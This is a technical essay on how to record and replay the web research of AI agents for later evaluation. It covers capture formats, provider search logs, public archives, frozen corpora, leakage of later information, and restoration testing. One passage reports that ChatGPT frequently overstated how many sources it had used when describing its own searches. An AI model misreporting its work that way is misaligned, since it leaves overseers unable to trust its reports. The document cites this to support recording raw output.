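A WARC (Web ARChive) file stores the traffic between browser and servers, including the headers and content of each response. HAR, another common format, records largely the same information, but WARC avoids storing duplicates. Replay software can later answer a browser's requests from either file, so that the page loads without the live web. How the page behaves still depends on the browser. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a secure page that includes a script from an insecure address. Before 2015,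 Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, would run the script, but current versions block it. A page recorded in 2010 may therefore do less today than it did originally. The archivist should save the browser in the container image for the same reason that she saves the inference stack with the weights.

*Toward Better Efficiency vs. Fidelity Tradeoffs in Web Archives* describes a choice that public archives face when they collect pages. Crawlers that run a full browser capture all of a page's resources but need much more computing power than lighter crawlers, which miss some. An archivist of agent sessions doesn't need a crawler if the harness opens pages itself. She can use a recording proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent and the web and saves a copy. The copy contains what that agent received, and the site doesn't have to be visited again.

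### What Web Execution Bundles add

Hantke, Snyder and colleagues argue that researchers should record what a page did as well as what it downloaded. Their open-source tool, WebREC, is a modified version of Chromium that a person can use normally or control with a program. It produces a bundle containing a screenshot, a HAR file and a graph of actions on the page, such as "this script added this element" or "this element requested this image". The sample command in their guide creates all three files at once.

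To measure fidelity, the team recorded the same visits to about 8,000 popular websites as bundles, HAR files and WARC files. They counted how often each page called certain browser functions, such as those that read or change a page's styling. They took the bundle counts from the graph and got the HAR and WARC counts by reloading each page from its recording. They then checked all three against a separate count made during the original visit.

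The bundles gave the exact count for 93% of the 42,179 combinations of website and function, compared with 54% for both HAR and WARC. When a bundle's count was wrong, it was nearly always higher, because WebREC detects some calls that the standard method misses. Replays of the HAR and WARC files had too few calls in about 42% of cases. The average difference across sites was 0.7% for the bundles and 13–14% for the replays. Some of the missing calls came from advertisements that load from a live server, and others probably came from checks for automated visitors.

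These figures overstate how useful bundles are for re-running an agent. The graph is accurate because it is a log of the original visit and can be read without running the page again. If a successor clicks a menu that the original agent ignored, the log doesn't show what would have happened. The evaluator then has to load the page from the bundle's HAR file, which has the same weaknesses as any other replay. Some replay failures may not matter, though, such as an advertisement that fails to load while an agent reads a documentation page.

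The log is mainly useful for answering questions that come up later. When Hantke, Snyder and colleagues repeated an earlier study of scripts embedded in web pages, the original program flagged 6,188 sites. After they found three errors in it and corrected them with the original researchers, it flagged 1,644. They couldn't correct the published results the same way because the original study had not released a dataset to run the repaired program on.

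Bundles are also reasonably small, averaging 10.2 MB per page: 8.2 MB for the HAR file, 1.5 MB for the behavior log and 0.4 MB for the screenshot. The HAR files that the team made with a proxy averaged 13.6 MB, because the proxy also recorded the browser's own background traffic, such as update checks. Bundles for the invented company's sample of 2,000 sessions, with three pages each, would take up about 61 GB. If the company kept bundles for all one million of a month's sessions until the archivist had drawn the sample, they would take up about 31 TB and cost roughly $700 a month in ordinary cloud storage.

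### Search on a provider's servers

A recording proxy can capture only traffic that passes through it. Many developers use a search tool run by the model's provider, which sends the query, receives the results and gives them to the model on its own servers. The developer receives only the answer and whatever else the provider chooses to return.

| Provider | Queries | Results | Text the model read |
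|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Address, title and age of each page | Encrypted, apart from quotations of up to 150 characters |
| OpenAI | Usually | All addresses consulted, if the developer asks for them | Not included in the documented output for text searches |
| Google | Yes | Addresses of cited pages | Not included |

Anthropic returns the content of each web search result as an encrypted block. To continue the conversation, a developer has to send the block back unchanged so that Anthropic can decrypt it for Claude. An archivist can save these blocks, and a later Claude model might be able to continue the session from them if Anthropic still accepts them. But people and other companies' models can't read the blocks, so a grader can't check whether they support the agent's claims.

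The filtering program can create another gap, because developers can tell Anthropic to leave the search results out of its response once the program has finished with them. This makes no difference to the model, but it removes even the list of pages from the transcript. The archivist should keep the default setting, which returns everything, or turn off filtering if a simpler record is worth the extra tokens.

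OpenAI reports each action as a search, a page being opened or a search within a page, and "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. By default, the developer sees only the addresses the model cited. The full list of addresses it consulted is often longer, and the developer has to request it in advance. The full list also includes labels for live sports, weather and finance feeds, which have no fixed page to save. OpenAI documents a way to get raw results for images, but for text it documents only the list of sources.

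Google returns the queries, the cited addresses and the code for a box of search suggestions, but not the ranked list of results. In another Google response format, the links lead through a Google server, and the title is only the website's name. If Google switches off those links, the archive will no longer identify the pages, so the archivist should follow each link at once and save the final address. xAI also returns citations and a list of sources that its model encountered.

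Asking the model what it read is not a good substitute for recording it. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, by rhyannonjoy, compared ChatGPT's descriptions of its own searches with the raw output from OpenAI's API. The model frequently overstated how many sources it had used, while the raw output contained the exact query and the list of URLs. These tests were run by one person, but they are consistent with the earlier advice not to treat an agent's closing message as evidence of what it did.

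Downloading the listed pages immediately after each search is better but still imperfect. The provider may have read an older copy from its index or reached the site from another country, so its version of a page may differ. Even if the versions are identical, the developer doesn't know which passages the model received.

Developers can avoid the problem by running the search themselves. Anthropic's *Search results* explains how a developer's own tool can pass results to Claude, which then cites them as it would results from its built-in search. All the text goes through the developer's harness, so a recorder can save it. But the developer has to choose this setup before the session. Switching tools also changes the work being archived, because an agent with a different search engine finds different pages. If a company's engineers normally use the built-in tool, switching only the sessions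 it plans to save would preserve an unusual setup.

AI companies that archive their own agents are in a better position because they can record the text before encrypting it. If they rely on another firm's search index, though, their contract with that firm may limit what they can keep.

### Using the Internet Archive instead

If nobody saved a page during the session, the Wayback Machine is the obvious place to look for a copy. Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues tested it and other public archives. For the home pages of the 5,000 most popular sites, the Wayback Machine had a copy from within six weeks of the requested date in 74% of cases. For 5,000 sites drawn from the top million, the figure was about 55%, compared with 7% for the next best archive. Adding the other archives barely improved coverage of the popular sites.

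Six weeks is a long time for a debugging session, though. When the team asked for copies from within a day of a given date, the Wayback Machine had them for 57% of the top 20,000 sites. These were all home pages, which archives visit often, and probably far more often than a thread in a bug tracker. If the maintainers documented the fault on April 20 and the nearest copy dates from April 25, an evaluator who used that copy would give the successor the answer.

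The copy nearest to a requested date can also change. In the first three days after that date, the Internet Archive took in material from other sources, and each day more than 1,300 sites got a closer copy. After four days there were almost no further changes. An archivist who relies on the Wayback Machine should therefore record the exact time of the copy as well as the requested date.

A single archived page can also combine material from different times. The archive saves the HTML, images, style sheets and scripts separately. When someone opens the page, the archive supplies the version of each file saved closest to the time of the HTML. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues) describes a page whose logo was saved three minutes after its HTML, and reports that such gaps can reach many years. A chart or table that loads separately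 could therefore contain figures from a different month than the text around it.

An archived page can break even when the archive has every file, because archives rewrite the page's links and scripts so that the browser requests files from the archive instead of the original site. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, found such faults in 15% of archived pages and reduced the share to 9% by repairing the most widely used archiving software. One page had lost its carousel of images. Their method compares how scripts ran during the original capture and during replay, and fewer than 10% of the pages it flags are false alarms. Comparing screenshots or browser errors gives false alarms about 70% of the time, so screenshots alone are not a reliable way to check a capture.

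The same problems make it hard to prove that an archived page is unaltered. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days, and hashed everything on the page each time. More than 88% of the pages produced at least two different hashes, and about one in six of those produced a new hash every time. The causes included scripts, changing banners that the archives add, and embedded files that came from different copies. Hashing the WARC file would avoid these problems, but public archives rarely let outsiders download it. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), by the web-archiving research group WS-DL, shows a saved page that looks different now even though its source files have almost certainly stayed the same.

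Some sites also treat archives differently from other visitors. Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues found 212 sites whose live and archived headers differed in ways that redirects and old copies did not explain. Of these, 93 left out their security headers whenever a visitor identified itself as the Internet Archive's crawler. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) found that a site can also keep control of its archived page, and change it later, through the content it serves to the archive. Every archive they examined had at least one weakness of this kind.

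The Wayback Machine can still provide independent confirmation of the company's record. Anyone can use its Save Page Now service to request a copy of a public page, and a copy made during the session would show that the company did not invent its own. But the request also reveals to an outside organisation which page interests the company, so the archivist may have to do without this confirmation for unreleased research.

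### Permission to keep the copy

A web capture usually copies a whole article, manual or discussion, which is normally under copyright. In the United States, a company would probably rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and libraries copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them, and keep the copies to verify their results. Companies can also copy works for mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, but may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. It is unclear whether re-running an agent on saved pages would count as mining.

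The risk is smaller if the copies stay in an archive that only a few evaluators can use. The company can then publish the addresses, times and hashes without the text. An outsider who already has a copy of a page can use the hash to check whether it matches the archived copy.

Contracts can be stricter than copyright law. Google's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS*, from April 2024, barred customers from storing, caching or copying answers based on Google Search, with some exceptions. Kakei's *Grounding with Google Searchの再整理*, a developer's working notes, includes a later extract from Google Cloud's terms. Under those terms, customers may keep the text of displayed answers for 30 days, but only to evaluate and improve how they display it. They may also store it in a user's chat history. A ten-year archive would exceed the 30-day limit. The company should check the terms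 in force at the time of the session and save them with the sample.

Many websites' terms forbid automated visits. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues admit that they may have broken some sites' terms by visiting 10,000 sites without checking whether each allowed it. They judged this acceptable because they made only one ordinary request to each site per experiment and because other researchers would benefit. Recording an agent's own visit adds no requests, but the site may still forbid the visit or the copy.

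A subscription may let employees read a paywalled article without letting the company keep a permanent copy. Raw traffic from a logged-in session can also contain cookies that would let someone else use the account, so the archivist has to remove them before storing the file. The Internet Archive lists login pages, paywalls and the blocking of automated visitors among the reasons it can't save everything, so the company's own capture is most likely to be the only one for pages behind these barriers.

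If an owner refuses permission, the archivist should delete the text but keep the rest of the record, including the reason for the deletion. Dropping the whole session would bias the sample towards work that relied on freely available documentation.

### The minimum record for each search and page

In the example manifest, the line "web_record" contains the hash of a file that lists every search and every page the agent opened. Each entry needs at least the following:

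| Field | For a search | For a page |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact query and the number of the tool call | The address requested and the final address after redirects |
| Time | When the request left and when the response arrived, in universal time | The same |
| Settings | Provider, tool version, location, language, account, filters and limits on results | Browser and version, location, language, login status and whether scripts ran |
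| Results | Every result in order, with its address, title, date and snippet | Status code, and any login page or test for automated visitors |
| Text shown to the model | The exact text after any filtering or shortening | The exact text after conversion, with the point where the harness cut it |
| Raw response | Everything the search service returned | A WARC file, HAR file or bundle, plus a screenshot if the model received images |
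| Hash | One for the raw response and one for the text | The same |

Settings are easy to leave out of the record. *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (2022) surveyed 117 papers from leading security and privacy conferences and found that researchers often did not document their setup, even though small differences can change the results. The record should also include the tool's version, because the version of Anthropic's search tool determines whether Claude filters the results by default.

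The archivist should compute the hash from the raw response, before any software converts it or opens it in a browser. Otherwise she will get changing hashes, as Aturban and colleagues did. The separate hash of the text shows whether a later version of the harness still extracts the same words from the same page.

Failures also need entries. Anthropic reports a failed search inside a response with a successful status code, and a search that finds nothing returns an empty list. A recorder that checks only the status code would treat both as normal results. If the agent gave up on the bug tracker because the site asked it to prove it was human, an evaluator who sees only a missing page might conclude that the agent was careless.

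The record should include a note when a provider withholds something, such as "text: encrypted by provider", because an empty field could also mean that the model received nothing, that the recorder failed or that the archivist removed the text later. The pages behind the top few search results that the agent did not open are also worth saving, in case a successor opens them.

Finally, the archivist should open each capture on the day of the session with the network disconnected. If a documentation page loads without its code examples, the live page is probably still online, so she can record it again and label the second copy with the time it was made.

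## Replaying web research for an agent that searches differently

A good web record lets an evaluator repeat the original agent's research exactly, but it covers only the path that agent took. For the training bug, the archive holds one set of search results, the three pages the agent opened and perhaps a few others from the top of the list. A successor might instead search for "loss drops after resuming from checkpoint" and then request the library's release notes. The original run never made these off-path requests, so the archive may not contain responses to them. The replies the successor receives can change its score considerably.

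### How often a run leaves the archive

Suppose that each request a successor makes has a 95% chance of being in the archive. If the requests are independent, the chance that a run of 40 requests stays inside the archive is:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

If the archive held 95% of the pages agents request, a run of 40 requests would miss two pages on average, and only about 13% of such runs would find every page. Forty requests is long for a run but not extreme, since *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) allows agents up to 50 actions for each web-research task. For 90% of 40-request runs to find every page, the archive would have to hold 99.7% of the pages agents request.

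An agent that pursues an unusual idea will request several unusual pages in a row, so real requests are not independent. Suppose 90% of runs find every page they request in the archive and the other 10% find only half. Average coverage is still 95%, but now 90% of runs stay inside the archive. An evaluator should therefore count both the missing pages and the runs that leave the archive.

Missing pages do the most harm to agents that search a lot. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025), a test of web-research agents, reports that GPT-4.1 made about 9 searches per question and GPT-5 about 22. If an archive had a 95% chance of covering each search, independently of the others, it would cover every search GPT-4.1 made on 63% of questions, but every search GPT-5 made on only 32%. GPT-5 was also much more accurate, so an incomplete archive would hold back the better model more.

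The original model has a further advantage because the archive consists of pages it requested, and it will probably request many of them again when rerun. Suppose the original model fixes 55% of bugs when it gets every page and a successor fixes 70%, and that either model's success rate is 30 percentage points lower in runs where a page is missing. If the original model requests only archived pages in 80% of its runs and the successor does so in 13%, the original will score 49% and the successor 44%, even though the successor is the better model.

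A small archive can also make a task too easy. The original agent mostly opened pages that looked useful, so a successor whose search tool offers only those pages has much less searching to do. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents needed to answer each question, it answered 93% correctly. When it had to find them among 100,000 documents, it answered 35% correctly with the better of two search engines.

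### Strict replay

In strict replay, the software returns a recorded result if the successor's request matches a recorded one, and otherwise returns an error. This preserves exactly what the original agent saw and needs only the session's record. If each request has a 95% chance of matching a recorded one, a run of five requests from a decision point will finish without an error 77% of the time.

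The evaluator has to decide what counts as a match. Two addresses that differ only in a tracking code can safely count as the same page. Queries are harder to match because two people rarely word them the same way. If the software returns the results of the most similar recorded query, the successor benefits from the old agent's choice of words.

If the successor requests a page that was not archived, an ordinary "page not found" error would be false and might lead it to conclude that the library has no release notes. A message that the page is missing from the archive would be accurate, but the successor would learn from it that it is in a test, which could change how it behaves.

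The evaluator can't just discard the runs that request pages missing from the archive, because the remaining runs are the ones most like the original agent's research. It is better to report a range. Suppose 60 of 100 runs use only archived pages and 39 of them succeed, while 12 of the other 40 succeed despite missing pages. If a missing page never helps, the success rate with a complete web would be between 51% and 79%. That range is often too wide to tell which model is better, which is a good reason to save more pages in the first place.

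### Saving more than the agent asked for

An archivist can save more pages than the original agent requested by following the links on each recorded page. The archivist can also give the same task to several other agents on the day of the session and save everything they request. These agents should come from different developers, since models from one family may search alike.

*Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark from the research company FutureSearch, comes close to this. Its 2025 version has 89 tasks, such as finding the original source of a claim. A system called RetroSearch gives agents stored pages instead of the live web. The median number of stored pages per task ranges from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence on a question. Bosse and colleagues report that agents perform comparably on the stored pages and the live web. The similar overall results are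 encouraging, but a model with unusual search habits could still do worse on the stored pages.

An archivist can measure coverage by leaving one agent out. If five agents have worked on the task, she builds the archive from the requests of four, counts how many of the fifth's requests it can answer, and repeats this for each of the others. The result will probably overestimate coverage for a successor released years later, but it is much better than assuming 95%.

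Storage is affordable if the archivist saves only some pages in full. The Web Execution Bundles described earlier average 10.2 MB per page, so a session with 10,000 pages would take up about 100 GB. The invented company's 2,000 sessions would then take up 204 TB and cost roughly $4,700 a month in ordinary cloud storage. Documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* average about 32,000 characters, so the text of the same pages would take up around 650 GB and cost about $15 a month. A sensible compromise is to keep full captures of the pages the original agent opened and only the text of the rest.

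A store of saved pages, however large, doesn't determine which pages a new query should return. According to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026), FutureSearch's forecasting benchmark *Bench to the Future* handled this by sending the query to live Google and returning only results that were in its store. The pages are then old, but their order reflects Google's current ranking.

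### A frozen corpus with its own search engine

A frozen corpus avoids that problem because the archivist keeps a search engine with it. Every agent searches the same documents with the same engine, so the same query always returns the same results. *BrowseComp-Plus* is a detailed example of how to build such a corpus.

It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is an article on the science of bread. BrowseComp doesn't include the pages that support its answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find them.

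They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it to find a web page supporting each clue. It failed to do so for 124 questions. For another 137, at least one page could not be downloaded, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. That left 1,005 questions for 14 university students, who spent over 400 hours checking them. For every clue, the students marked the words in the document that confirmed it, and then judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. When students checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

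The corpus also needed misleading documents, or the search would have been too easy. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and downloaded up to 100 results for each. After they removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about 6 documents with evidence, 3 of which contain the answer, and 76 misleading ones.

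They then tested the same models with different search engines. BM25 is a traditional method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match texts that express the same idea in different words. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
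|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

Every model did better with the neural engine, but some gained much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about 5 points with BM25 and lost to it by 8 with the neural engine. An evaluator who tests with only one search engine could therefore rank two models in the wrong order for users with a different engine. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) add that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, between its two scores on the frozen corpus.

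Scores also depend on how much of each document the agent can read. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35% to 44% when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. An archive therefore has to include the search engine's weights and index, the number of results it returns and the length at which it cuts them off.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether 100,000 documents are enough by adding other web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million. With the neural engine, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and the score of Search-R1, an open model trained to search, fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both scores rose slightly. Both models still did better with the neural engine than with BM25, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the smaller corpus. But they tested only two models, both weak. Scores from corpora of different sizes are also not comparable, since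 Qwen3-32B lost almost a third of its correct answers when the corpus grew.

The checking guarantees that the corpus contains one complete route to each answer, but a successor may try a different one. Strict replay would then return an error that the evaluator can count. A frozen corpus returns the five closest documents for any query, so nobody notices that the page the successor wanted is missing. The corpus also omits 436 of the original questions, keeping only those for which o3 or a student could find downloadable pages. An archivist who dropped sessions for the same reasons would no longer have a representative sample.

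An archivist could build a similar corpus for the training bug. She would confirm that the saved pages are enough to identify the fault, then add pages that other engineers' queries about falling losses and restarts would have returned that day.

#### Larger and more specialised corpora

*BrowseComp-Plus* has puzzles with short answers, while people more often ask loosely worded questions that need a long reply. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) pairs 84 questions from Bing's search logs with a corpus of about 11 million web pages. Agents can search the corpus or fetch a page by its address. The benchmark scores their final answers and their use of these tools, including whether the addresses they request are valid. An archive that used such a check would have to distinguish addresses that never existed from those of pages it failed to save, so that agents are not penalized for gaps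 in the archive.

*AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) is designed for a web in which sites no longer let outside agents read their pages directly. The benchmark has 18.4 million documents from 100 websites, and in its main setting each site has its own AI agent that searches the site and replies to the user's agent. Models usually did worse in this setting than with one search engine covering all the sites, although the gap was smaller for larger models. If real websites adopt this arrangement, preserving their pages won't be enough to replay an agent's research, because the answers will also depend on each site owner's model.

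*T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the search separately from the answer. The agent returns up to ten passages and is scored on the share of the known evidence they contain. Averaged over seven benchmarks, this share ranged from 49% to 63% depending on the search engine. BM25 was the best engine tested on some benchmarks and the worst on *BrowseComp-Plus*, so an evaluator can't correct for a change of engine by adding a fixed number of points. A public demonstration can switch the same agent from a fixed corpus to the live web, which would make it easy to test it on both.

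### Filling gaps with dated copies

When a successor asks for a page that the archive doesn't have, the software could look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine. It should take the last copy from before the session, even if a later one is closer in time, so that the successor doesn't see information from after the session. Suppose this fills half the gaps, raising coverage from 95% to 97.5%. The chance that all 40 requests in a run can be answered rises from 13% to 36%.

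The Wayback Machine's main limitation is that it can supply a page but not the ranked results a search engine would have returned on a past date. Its coverage is also uneven, as the previous section described, and a page may combine files from different times. El Lahib and colleagues named it as a possible remedy for leaks of later information but did not test it. Evaluators who use it should label each page they take from it, so that they can check whether the evaluation results change without those pages.

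### Rebuilt websites

Stored pages are of little use when an agent has to operate a website, for example to fill in a form or place an order. Researchers instead build working copies of sites and run them on their own computers. Examples include WebArena, the benchmark with self-hosted sites that ServiceNow repaired, and REAL, a set of simulations of real websites. A working copy can respond to any click, including those the original agent never made. But each copy takes a lot of work to build, so these benchmarks cover only a few sites.

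A successor may also be used to websites that look different from the old copy. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how much this matters, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site has six versions that imitate different eras of web design and are partly based on pages in the Internet Archive. The oldest versions may have a search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents, while a recent one has icons and pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and goals stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the design. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

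The effect depended heavily on whether the model received the page's HTML code or screenshots, and the designs changed more in appearance than in code. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads text and images, succeeded at 20% to 28% of tasks when it received the code. When it received screenshots with labels on the buttons and links, its success rate ranged from under 3% on the oldest version to 21% on the fourth.

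Training on a single version made a model much more sensitive to design. After Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on the oldest version, it succeeded at 23% of tasks on that version but only 10% on the fifth, down from 19% before training. When trained on the first five versions, it succeeded at about 30% of tasks on the sixth, which it had not seen, compared with 23% without training.

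All the models in these experiments were small, and people succeeded at 97% of the tasks, so larger models may cope much better with unfamiliar designs. But an old model that was trained on the websites of its time could have an advantage on a copy of one of them. If a later model does badly on the copy, the evaluator can run it on the same task with a newer design to see whether the interface was the problem.

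### A model that imitates a search engine

A language model can also simulate the search engine by generating plausible results for any query. ZeroSearch, a method for training search agents, does this to avoid paying for real searches. Such a model never returns an error, but the pages it describes may not exist. For the training bug, it could generate documentation for a setting that the data-loading library never had, and a successor that relied on it would fail. The results could also reveal the solution if the model had learned it in training.

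*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that small agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained with live access. This doesn't measure how accurate an imitation of the web would be in an evaluation. But unless someone shows that an imitation ranks models as the real web did, its only safe use in an archive is to test whether the replay software works.

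### Leakage from the future

The easiest alternative to storing pages is to search the live web and ask the search engine to exclude everything dated after the session. El Lahib and colleagues tested this with 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they retrieved about 100 pages from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model then judged whether each page contained information from after that day.

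| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Many of the leaks came from pages that their owners had updated. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, passed a filter for November 2021 although it listed launches up to 2023. Others came from new material around an old article, as when an article from 2016 appeared next to a link about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Some pages had the wrong date, including one labelled as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Even an omission can reveal an outcome, since a timeline of US-Iran relations that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows there was none by 2024.

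To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave away the answer or strongly hinted at it. The pages available at the time had hardly helped, so an evaluator who relied on the filter could have credited the model with a skill it didn't have. The effect would be smaller across all questions, because these 93 were chosen for their leaks and the model saw the leaking pages without the harmless ones.

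Leaks become more common as questions age. For questions that opened in 2021, 46% of the pages from Google contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Even 27% is far too high for an evaluator repeating last year's debugging session.

Removing the leaking pages doesn't fully solve the problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a page may have contained something misleading before it was updated. Suppose the library's documentation used to state wrongly that the loader continues from where it stopped, and the maintainers have since corrected it. If the evaluator removes the corrected page, the successor never sees the mistake that the original agent had to overcome.

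The order of the results can leak information too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They suggest using a search method with no knowledge of events, such as word matching, or an older neural engine. Both may return worse results than a modern search engine, but an archivist who saved the engine at the time of the session would already have one from the right period.

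#### When the answers themselves are online

Benchmark answers become searchable once someone publishes them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25% of them, though some of these matches were probably coincidences. For 14%, the results contained both the answer and much of the question's text.

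Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied what happens when an agent finds such a page. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six medical benchmarks. For about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer. The agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time one step later.

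The effect on total scores was smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated it at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. But they detected an explicit answer for only 3 of them, which could account for at most 2 points. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it would have got nearly all of them right anyway. An evaluator therefore has to look for leaks in the transcripts, because they may not be apparent from the final score.

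Restricting the search to trusted sources helps only if the questions come from somewhere else. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles. Deep Research Bench addresses leakage more directly. About a quarter of its tasks are based on published analyses, which it blocks agents from opening.

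Solutions to archived development work can leak in the same way. If the invented company's repository is public, the engineer's merged fix is online, and a successor with live search might find those eleven lines. The company's internal search is just as risky, since a colleague may have written a report on the bug the following week. The evaluator should also restore internal documents as they were before the session.

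### The case for testing on the live web

Some researchers prefer the live web despite these problems. In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that look for datasets, one using Google Search and the other Google Dataset Search. They took their 58 queries from an existing benchmark but did not use its fixed collection of documents. They argue that static collections go out of date, and that agents should have to deal with the disorder of billions of real pages.

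They found that about 29% of the results from the agent using Google Search were articles discussing data or portals that required further searching, rather than pages with the data itself. A tidy collection could easily hide this problem. Live testing can also include login pages, CAPTCHAs and slow servers, which users' agents face every day.

Unlike a replay, a live test measures how well a model works with the web as it is now. Suppose the original model fixed 50% of the bugs in a sample in 2026, and its successor fixes 65% of them with live search in 2027. If the original model fixes 60% when run again with live search in 2027, then 10 of the 15 points come from changes to the web, such as better documentation, and 5 come from the change of model. The evaluator can separate these effects only if somebody kept the original weights runnable.

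Live and fixed tests can also support each other. The Google researchers saved the text of every page at the time of the query, so that later changes or deletions would not affect the grading. FutureSearch tests models on stored pages and also runs its *Deep Research Bench* on commercial research tools that use the live web. An evaluator who records each live run in full can use the recordings as an archive for later fixed tests.

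### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Method | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Would the successor have taken a better next step? | Strict replay over a few requests from a decision point | Number of runs with off-path requests |
| Would it have done the whole task better with the web of that time? | Widened capture with a saved search engine, plus dated copies for the gaps | Coverage measured by leaving one agent out, and scores with and without the dated copies |
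| Which model is better at finding and using information? | Frozen corpus with at least two search engines | A separate score for each engine |
| Can it operate a website whose design has changed? | Rebuilt website in several versions | A separate score for each version |
| Which model works better for users today? | Live web, with both models run in the same week | The date, and any leaked answers in the transcripts |

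A date filter isn't reliable enough for any of these comparisons, but it can help find candidate pages for a corpus if someone then checks them for information from after the cutoff date. An archivist who doesn't yet know which question people will ask should save the widened capture, because an evaluator can later use it for strict replay or turn it into a frozen corpus. She can't recover the extra pages from a record of one agent's path.

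## Checking that an archived sample still reproduces

An archived sample can include the weights, the harness and a wide web capture and still fail to run. The archivist should test each sample on the day she saves it, while she can still copy anything she forgot from the original system. She should then repeat the test at intervals, because an expired certificate or a changed driver can break a sample even when its files are intact.

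### The restoration test

The test starts on a clean machine that contains only what the archive provides. *BenchMeUp* (2026), which describes software that uses agents to build programming benchmarks, reports that in 108 of 198 tasks, a stage that worked in the agent's own container failed in a fresh one. The most common reason was that the stage relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

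Next, without running the model, the archivist applies the saved reference solution and checks that the grader gives it full marks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes such a check on 397 coding environments, each with 20 patches known to be correct. Only 225 environments passed without repair. An AI model repaired another 167 by editing their build instructions, and the researchers dropped the other five. A pass applies only to the exact container image tested, so an image rebuilt from the same instructions needs a new test.

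Repeating this step also reveals unreliable tests. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, excludes tasks whose tests give inconsistent results over five runs. The archivist can also exclude samples with inconsistent tests, but she should keep those the agent solves only some of the time. If she kept only the samples the agent solved the first time, its success rate would fall the next time even if nothing had changed, because some of the first successes were luck.

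The original model then attempts each task several times, and these attempts become the baseline for later tests. The archived session is a poor baseline, partly because the engineer may have helped the agent with follow-up prompts that a rerun won't include.

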